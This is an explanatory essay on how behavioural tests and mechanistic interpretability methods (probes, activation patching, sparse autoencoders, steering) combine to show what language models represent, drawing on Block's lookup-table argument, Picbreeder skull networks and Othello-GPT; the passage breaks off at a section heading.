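# Combining behavioural tests with internal analysis to judge what AI systems represent and can do

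## What behaviour and internal analysis can each show

Researchers have two sources of evidence about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system represents and can do. In a behavioural test, they set questions or tasks and score the answers, using only the system's inputs and outputs. In internal analysis, also called mechanism analysis or mechanistic interpretability, they study the numbers a system computes while producing an answer, and often change some of them to see how the output changes. Most of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places the first large wave of studies that read linguistic properties out of networks between 2016 and 2019. By mid-2024, researchers could extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters.

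Very different processes can produce the same answers, so we can't tell from a system's answers alone which process it used. Internal analysis can find a pattern inside a network, but that pattern may be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### Right answers from a stored table

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for the first point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge converses by typing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block considered a stronger version of that idea, that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and described a machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent.

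Block describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. English has finitely many words, so two people could type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. A large team goes through them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Although the machine replies sensibly to everything, Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies comes from the people who wrote them.

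The obvious objection to Block's memorising machine is its size. Block estimated that there are roughly 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition of intelligence makes a claim about a concept, so a counterexample need only be conceivable to refute it. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) disagrees, defending the Turing test on the ground that no memorising machine could pass it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner process.

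The size objection has force for systems that exist, because no computer can hold 10^1500 conversations. A long and unpredictable exchange therefore rules out the pure table. It does not rule out a mixture, such as the one Block himself sketched, which combines a modest store of conversations with a set of verbal tricks. Present language models seem to be mixtures too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects evidence that a single model can recite fragments of its training text, exploit statistics of word sequences, apply heuristics (shortcuts that work on some inputs without following the general rule) and use much more general mechanisms. We then need to ask which of these produces the answers on a given task. Some networks even switch mechanisms during training. They first memorise their training examples and much later abruptly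 begin to answer unseen examples correctly, while their answers on the training examples are right both before and after the switch.

Testing on unseen examples does bring that difference out, and it is a behavioural test. Well-designed behavioural tests can reveal a lot without internal analysis. A century ago, for example, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do sums by tapping his hoof. As Grzankowski (2024) recounts in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, investigators questioned Hans with and without blinders, with and without his handler, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues.

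Grzankowski worries that people testing language models lack the background knowledge that makes inferences from behaviour to inner workings safe elsewhere. When a child passes a test designed for people, evolutionary biology and brain science give independent reasons to think that the child's brain works much as an adult's does. A language model has a different substrate and was trained on a large part of the internet. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of how the model achieved it, and the most direct way to get the missing support is to examine the model's internals.

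### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Low scores can also mislead. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Block made a similar distinction between a capacity and a disposition. A paralysed person, for example, keeps the capacity to converse but loses the disposition to answer.

The *n*-back task is a standard test of human working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and the subject says whether the current letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. Gong and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that accuracy dropped steeply from 1-back to 3-back. They concluded that the model had a working-memory limit of about three items, close to the human limit. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, repeated the experiment with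 several models, using 50 sequences of 24 letters for each version of the task. The models had to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched, so a wrong answer showed which letter the model had retrieved.

The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, retrieved the right letter every time at 1-back, 9% of the time at 2-back and 8% at 3-back. It made systematic errors by continuing to do the 1-back task. Even after instructions and a worked demonstration of 2-back, it assigned the highest probability to answers that fitted 1-back. When given short practice sequences with feedback, as human subjects are, it never produced two correct answers in a row. A mid-performing model, Gemma 2 27B, began 2-back correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through. The strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved 99% of letters correctly at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. Its accuracy at judging match or no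 match was 83% at 8-back and 78% at 9-back, and rose to 90% on both when the prompt started with examples that progressed from 1-back upwards.

Those last figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because only 8 of the 24 letters are matches and a system that always answered "different" would score 67%. Retrieval is the better measure, and there the model scored 75% and 66%, or 80% on both with the graded examples. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models generally have a memory limit of three. Qwen 1.5 14B was doing a different task, so the test did not measure its memory, and we cannot conclude that it had a good memory and had only misunderstood the task.

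### What a language model computes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It first replaces each token in the text with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP each add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating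 them and dividing each result by the total. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. They change with the input, while the weights, which determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's, stay fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights to better predict the next token, but nobody specifies the intermediate steps of the computation. Researchers can inspect every activation and weight, a level of detail no brain scan provides, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

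### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about parts of speech, a researcher records the activations for many words with known parts of speech, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The usual linear probe has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

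where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ contains one row of weights for each label, $b$ contains one constant for each label, and $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability that the probe gives to label $y$. Each row of $W$ picks out a direction in activation space, and the probe asks how far $h$ extends along it.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a property. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. The mutual information is at least the initial uncertainty minus the probe's average prediction error, both measured in bits. With two equally common labels, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so an average error of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information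 about the property.

A flexible probe can learn much of a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real parts of speech was almost the same as the linear probe's, but its high control score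 shows that it could have learned nearly any labelling.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested an unusual probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests found it the most selective. According to the paper, the control task assumes that all success on random labels comes from the probe, but the activations may also help, for instance by making word identity easy to read. A control also has to rule out the shortcut that matters in the particular study. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position.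 The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat that control.

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that the model may not rely on it. One way to test whether it does is to remove the direction the probe found and see whether the model's performance suffers. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

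### Changing activations

Activation patching is the most common intervention, and it takes three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean input and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The first run processes the clean prompt and saves the activations. The second processes the corrupted prompt. The third processes the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activations of one component with those saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that separates the two cases. To measure the shift, take as the score the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and compute

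$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

Suppose the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run scores −4, and the patched run scores 2. A score of 4 means that "Paris" is about 55 times as probable as "Rome". The effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch restored three-quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score.

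When patching a component's activations leaves the output unchanged, the component may still carry information the answer needs. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, overlooks this when it says that the information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider an answer that requires two components together. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run for only one component changes nothing. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run exposes both, because damage to either breaks the answer. The first direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary. When either component is enough on its own, the second test is the one that misses them. Real models contain such backups, and when researchers disable certain attention heads, others take over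 part of the work. In one study the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would make an important part look less than a third as important as it is.

Patching results also depend on the prompts used, so whether they hold for other prompts needs separate testing. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians. It will miss any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. Zhang and Nanda found that the way of corrupting a prompt can also change the conclusion. Earlier work had added random noise to the subject of a sentence and found that factual recall in the model GPT-2 XL peaked sharply around the sixteenth layer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in a similar name instead, the peak nearly vanished. They suspect that the noise pushes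 the network into abnormal states, and they recommend swapping names instead.

Probes and patching both require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders reduce that dependence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

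Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and each $f_i$ is its strength on the current input. Training penalises non-zero strengths, so only a few directions are active at once. Many respond to one recognisable property or thing, and researchers call these directions features. People or other models label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. Barez and colleagues list several failures of the method, including features that never activate, duplicates, and sets of features that change when training starts from a different random seed. A list of features is therefore one possible description of the activations and may not match the parts the network itself uses. Circuit tracing follows chains of features from a prompt to an answer, so it has the same limit.

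Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which is evidence against its being a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can drive what the model writes. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes when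 someone asks for directions in San Francisco. Removing the feature or patching it at ordinary strengths would test that better.

### When a state has a content

Philosophers and cognitive scientists ask more of a representation than machine-learning papers often do, where any intermediate activation may go by the name. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how different fields use the word, starts from the idea of an internal state that has meaning or stands in for something. The term semantic content refers to what a state stands for in this sense. Harding proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

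1. They carry information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. They can be mistaken about the property.

Harding gives the example of a model that classifies sentences by grammaticality and wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This assumes that some internal state indicates parts of speech, that later layers use that state to classify the sentence, and that here the state indicates the wrong part of speech. An experimenter could test the explanation by setting the state to the value it has for nouns. If the model then labels the sentence grammatical, the error was probably in that state.

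Decoding with a probe tests only the first condition, that a state carries information about a property. This condition is easy to meet, since smoke carries information about fire without representing anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment while no state of the system functions as a representation of it. Control tasks make the evidence for the first condition more trustworthy by showing how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself, but they don't test the second condition. Testing the second requires interventions, which Harding says should reduce the information about one property and leave everything else in the activations unchanged. This is difficult because the same vector carries information about many properties at once.

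Philosophers disagree about the third condition, that a state must be able to misrepresent. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats this as part of what representation is, and gives the example of a neuron that detects edges, which misrepresents when it fires and no edge is present. This is an error only if the neuron has the function of indicating edges. Following the same reasoning, Beckmann and Queloz suggest that training can supply such functions in a language model because it selects internal states for their effects. *Representation in large language models* (2025) largely agrees with Harding about information and use but drops misrepresentation from the criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The condition is still useful in practice, because cases where a state doesn't match the facts show whether the output follows the state.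 Without such cases, it is hard to tell a state that tracks a property from one that tracks something that usually accompanies it. Harding, too, offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. Even people who doubt that training on text alone could give a model's states any meaning about the world can apply the conditions to properties of the text itself, such as being a noun.

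### Semantic richness and component capabilities

Block said his machine lacked the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, but admitted he could not say much about what this richness was. Part of the idea can be made testable by defining semantic richness as how many distinctions a system represents, how finely they are structured, and how much they affect one another. (Psychologists already use the term more narrowly, for the amount of information people associate with a word.) A model with separate internal states for the Golden Gate Bridge, for bridges and for transit infrastructure makes more distinctions than a model with one state for all bridges. It is richer still if changing its state for the Golden Gate Bridge also changes what it infers about traffic or San Francisco. Many features that never influenced one another would add much less richness.

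A component capability is a smaller ability that contributes to a larger one and that researchers can test or disable separately. The *n*-back task requires at least three: retrieving the letter from *n* steps back, comparing it with the current one, and keeping to the same *n* for the whole sequence. Hu and Lewis recorded which letter Gemma 2 27B retrieved, so they could see that it stopped keeping to the same *n* partway through. Behavioural tests of this kind can suggest how an ability divides into components. Researchers need interventions to test whether the network divides it in the same way. If it does, an intervention should be able to damage one component and spare the others.

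Both notions are matters of degree. A state may carry most of the information about a property or only a little, and how much later layers depend on it may vary widely between inputs. Disabling a component may reduce a model's accuracy on the larger task by a tenth or almost entirely, and this drop can understate the component's normal role when backup components compensate.

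## Networks that behave alike but differ inside

Block's table machine was a thought experiment, but researchers can also compare real networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour on those inputs. Researchers can also view any single neuron as a picture by colouring each pixel according to how strongly the neuron responds to it.

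### One skull, two networks

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated the parents, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to breed further, and one such line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

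Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a conventional layered form that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 training steps, the second network's skull looked identical to the original.

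The neurons in the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular, fine-grained patterns, and the left and right halves match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, such as producing the pattern shared by the two halves, and entangled because mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

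They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, but the picture is still a skull. In a network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks usually breaks the symmetry or smears the picture, and when a weight does change the apple's size, it also changes the stem. The published examples show each kind of network at its best, and the full set of weight changes is public.

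Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network might be just as orderly along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They re-expressed each layer in terms of the directions along which its activations vary most, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They then changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activations are described. The evolved network's skull still varied sensibly, while the trained network's still broke up.

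They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything resembling a face, so later changes built on it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the target, without requiring symmetry as an intermediate step. The evolutionary algorithm alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Woolley and Stanley (2011) used it to evolve networks towards a fixed target picture, the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

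### Why the difference might matter

Kumar and colleagues argue that even when two networks draw the same skull, how they draw it matters, because learning and creativity both start from what a network already has. Training moves a network to nearby weights, so if nearly all nearby weights give broken skulls, it will be hard to learn a new face from the old one. Creativity, on their account, requires varying some features of a thing while keeping others. A network that has stored a principle in several disconnected pieces may also fail to generalise it to areas where training examples are scarce, a problem they expect to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge.

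The experiment supports the first of these claims much better than the last. Training used every pixel of the picture, so there were no unfamiliar inputs on which the two networks could have differed. They differed in how they responded to changed weights, which bears directly on further learning but on generalisation only by analogy. The comparison also favours the evolved networks in one respect. Human users chose which pictures survived in each generation, and they probably preferred networks whose random variations looked meaningful to people, which is the quality the test measured.

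*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with models that can interpret images, instead of human users, choosing among the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, and its output usually still looked like a skull after its weights were changed. But the network did not divide neatly into features such as a mouth that opens. According to the paper, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open-ended search, because evolution also changed the network's layout while gradient descent worked on a fixed one.

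Gradient descent can also do better than it did in 2025. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons showed clearer and more symmetrical patterns. To score a network, the researchers changed each weight slightly and used an image-reading model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score was the share of weights that passed. Their networks scored above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while networks produced by three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three. The score is rough, since a weight that does nothing also passes.

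Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and added a second network that compresses the first one's activations and then rebuilds them. Training penalises the first network when the rebuilding fails, which pushes it towards regular activations. On the butterfly this gave more symmetrical neurons, though not from every random starting point. They then used the method to train a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on division modulo 97. With weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, the median model switched from memorising to solving unseen examples after 98,000 steps. Adding the best version of the new penalty cut this to 8,000. This is the closest thing so far to evidence that regular internals help generalisation, although the penalty may also speed up learning for some other reason.

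### Are large models fractured?

Nobody has carried out the skull comparison on a large language model, and it is hard to see how they could without an evolved counterpart that behaves the same way. Kumar and colleagues instead rely on odd patterns of success and failure. GPT-3 correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. They conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. But these are behavioural tests with only three trials each, and a single adding mechanism that sometimes received garbled inputs could produce the same pattern. GPT-4 gets such sums right, which Kumar and colleagues say could reflect either a unified mechanism or better coverage by fractured ones. They are right that behaviour can't settle which, but this also makes their hypothesis difficult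 to refute until someone has an internal measure of fracture.

The more recent evidence is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a result that GPT-5 follows instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning. They also cite several studies that found orderly curves and surfaces in language models' activations for counting, days of the week and colours. They suggest that models may be unified on topics with plenty of data and fractured on sparse ones. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that transformers trained to predict sequences generated by several separate hidden processes kept a separate part of their activations for each process, even when they had enough room to store every combination jointly. However, ordinary text may not divide into parts as cleanly as those data did. Identical behaviour can hide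 fractured internals in small picture-drawing networks, but it is unknown how common this is in large models.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If internal differences matter, they should help predict what a system will do on untested inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could reach perfect accuracy by checking the nesting or by counting. The models were then tested on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested, so a model that counts accepts them and one that checks nesting rejects them.

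All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but on unfamiliar ones they fell into groups. Some counted parentheses, and some came close to the nesting rule. Eighteen single-layer models instead accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have failed on half the negative examples.

Li and colleagues then used only familiar strings to look for a sign of the nesting rule in the models. A string breaks the rule wherever the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In some models, an attention head separates the positions where this happens from the others. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Such a head was present in 68% of the models that did so.

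They repeated the exercise with 79 models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model might move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't my dog who sing...") or correctly move the main one. Of the models with a head that attended to the main verb in familiar sentences, 76% followed the correct rule, and 85% of all the models that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the correct rule, so finding the head raised the probability that a model did so only from 67% to 76%.

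A fair test also has to show whether a model's internals reveal anything beyond what is already known from how it was trained. Li and colleagues measured this for the parenthesis models using the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
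|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone (depth, width, weight decay) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings are available, the settings alone give the best predictions, so examining the internals is unnecessary. The internals are useful when the settings are new.

Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads to spread their attention evenly, which erases the attention pattern. In models whose heads consistently attended to rule-breaking positions on the unfamiliar strings, accuracy fell, as expected if the heads helped to apply the rule. The more common kind of head attends to rule-breaking positions only when the string also ends on one, and in models with that kind, accuracy on unfamiliar strings surprisingly rose. The presence of these heads predicted that a model would apply the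 nesting rule, even though their attention patterns made it apply the rule less accurately. Such a head may be a side effect of learning the rule, or it may malfunction on strings of a new kind. On familiar strings the intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experimenter who tested only those would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), an earlier study of parenthesis models, warned against inferring a network's mechanism from its attention patterns, because later parts of the network can ignore them. Li and colleagues' result is compatible with that warning. Their attention head indicates which group a model belongs to without establishing how the model works. Using it requires a population of similar models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is known, which is rarely available for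 a large commercial model.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked which of a single model's answers are correct. In one of their five tasks, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had found where the model stores the results of comparing the price with each bound. The unfamiliar inputs included the same questions with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

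Their better method, counterfactual simulation, takes the activations that hold such an intermediate result, $V$, from the new question. It inserts them into runs on questions the model is known to answer correctly, leaving everything else in those runs, $B$, as it was. It then measures how often the model repeats the answer $Y$ that it gave to the new question:

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\,[\,P(Y \mid V, B)\,]$$

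If the answer stays the same across many backgrounds, it probably came through the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that it is right. If the answer changes, something else in the prompt probably produced it. On familiar inputs, this method was about as good as using the model's own confidence. On unfamiliar ones, it beat earlier methods, including probes trained on activations chosen without regard to what they cause, by 13.84% on average. It would miss an error if the model made the comparison wrongly but then used the result in the normal way.

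Huang and colleagues found that causally important activations best predict whether a model's answers are correct, while Li and colleagues found that the most common sign of the nesting rule was causally harmful to it. The two results concern different questions. A by-product can show which kind of model one has, but its link to correct answers within one model may break when the inputs change.

Both studies used tasks with simple structure or mechanisms that researchers had already mapped. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition announced in 2026 and named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, sets a much harder task. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed on changed versions (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). The organisers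 planned 180 problems and at least eight models. In their preliminary trials on one model, where guessing would score 50%, a simple probe reached 58.37% and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69.23%. The probe barely beat chance, since the spread across test rounds was 7.5 points for the probe and 10.13 for the classifier.

### Several explanations of one network

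A single network can also fit several explanations, which adds to the problem that several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed Boolean functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

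There are two usual strategies for explaining how a network produces a behaviour, and neither gave a unique answer when tested. The first finds a circuit, a set of connected parts that reproduces the behaviour, and then works out what each part does. This turned up several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. The second starts from a proposed algorithm, searches the activations for places where it could be implemented, and checks the match by intervention. This turned up several algorithms that matched the same network, and several places in the network where a single algorithm matched.

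A circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron gives a high value when both inputs are true and a low value otherwise. It computes "A and B" if a high value counts as "true", but "not both" if a high value counts as "false", and the interpretation of the next neuron then changes to match. The neurons' values are the same under both interpretations. Different algorithms can also agree on every output. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both compute XOR, but with different intermediate steps.

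Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique. An explanation that predicts behaviour and lets people control it is useful even if another does equally well. Li and colleagues similarly treat their attention heads as a tool for prediction, whether or not the network uses them. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, the same program can be correctly described as sorting a list and as repeatedly swapping neighbouring items.

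This works well for prediction or control. It works less well for finding out what a system represents or which component capabilities it has, because the two accounts of XOR differ on that point: only the first includes a step that detects both inputs being true. Researchers then need stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to hold under more interventions and on more kinds of input. These may eliminate some competing explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates for a large model to check how many remain.

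Some evidence suggests that descriptions of large models are not arbitrary. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes often divide activations differently, with one broad feature in a small autoencoder splitting into several narrow ones in a larger one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reasoned that if language models build their activations from a fixed set of features, a broad feature lost through splitting should eventually return in even larger autoencoders. It found cases where this happened. Those features are therefore less likely to be accidents of the autoencoder's size, but the model may still not use them.

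### Strong signals and important ones

Even a correct description of a network's activations can be misleading about how much its outputs depend on each property of the input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several properties of each input, some simple to compute and others complex. The task gave the properties equal importance and the networks learned to output them equally well, but the simple ones accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. Properties learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variation than those learned later.

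Methods that look for the largest patterns find simple properties first and may miss complex ones entirely. Sparse autoencoders can miss a complex property because leaving out its weak signal adds little to their reconstruction error. Comparisons between two networks, or between a network and a brain, can mislead for the same reason, as the two may look alike because they share a simple property even though they differ in complex ones. A probe aimed at a particular complex property can still find it.

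The same problem affects one of the checks on the skull. When Kumar and colleagues re-expressed the trained network's layers, they ordered the directions by how much the activations varied along them, so a weak but important regularity would be hard to spot. They also changed the weights at random, and this check avoids the problem because it relies on how the picture changes.

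## Board positions and maps in models trained on sequences

A model trained only on lists of moves in a board game, or of turns on journeys through a city, is never shown the board or a map. It may still form an internal state that represents the board or the city, which researchers call a world model. Most work on whether models do this goes back to two papers on the board game Othello, both published in 2023, though the first appeared online in 2022.

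Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight grid. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Each new disc must enclose a straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can therefore change many discs, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

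### Training on move lists

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board, so the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 were two arbitrary symbols. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games between people.

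On games it had not seen, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained a third version without any game that opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. This version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so the model can't have been reproducing memorised move sequences.

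They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the synthetic version. Probes with a hidden layer reduced this to 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25%, so the probe's own flexibility explains little of the improvement.

### Flipping one disc

To test whether the model used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe reported a different board. A small example shows the expected effect. Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns.

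1. Black opens at C5. This encloses White's disc on D5, which turns black. White's only remaining disc is on E4, and White has three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6.
2. An experimenter edits the activations so that D5 reads as white again, and leaves the other squares alone.
3. On the edited board, C6 is illegal, because it needed a black disc on D5 to enclose. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, because each encloses one black disc between itself and D5. C4 and E6 stay legal.
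4. If the model chooses moves from its represented board, its five most probable moves should now be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If it ignores the represented board, it should still favour C6.

The researchers ran 1,000 such tests on positions that can occur in play. For each test, they took the model's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal ones left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 tests on boards that no legal game can reach, like the edited one above, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. They had to edit several layers in succession, because later layers partly restored the original board from information the edit had not changed.

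This is strong evidence for Harding's second condition, that the system uses the information. It also bears on the third, since the edited state misrepresents the game so far and the model's predictions match the error.

### Mine and yours

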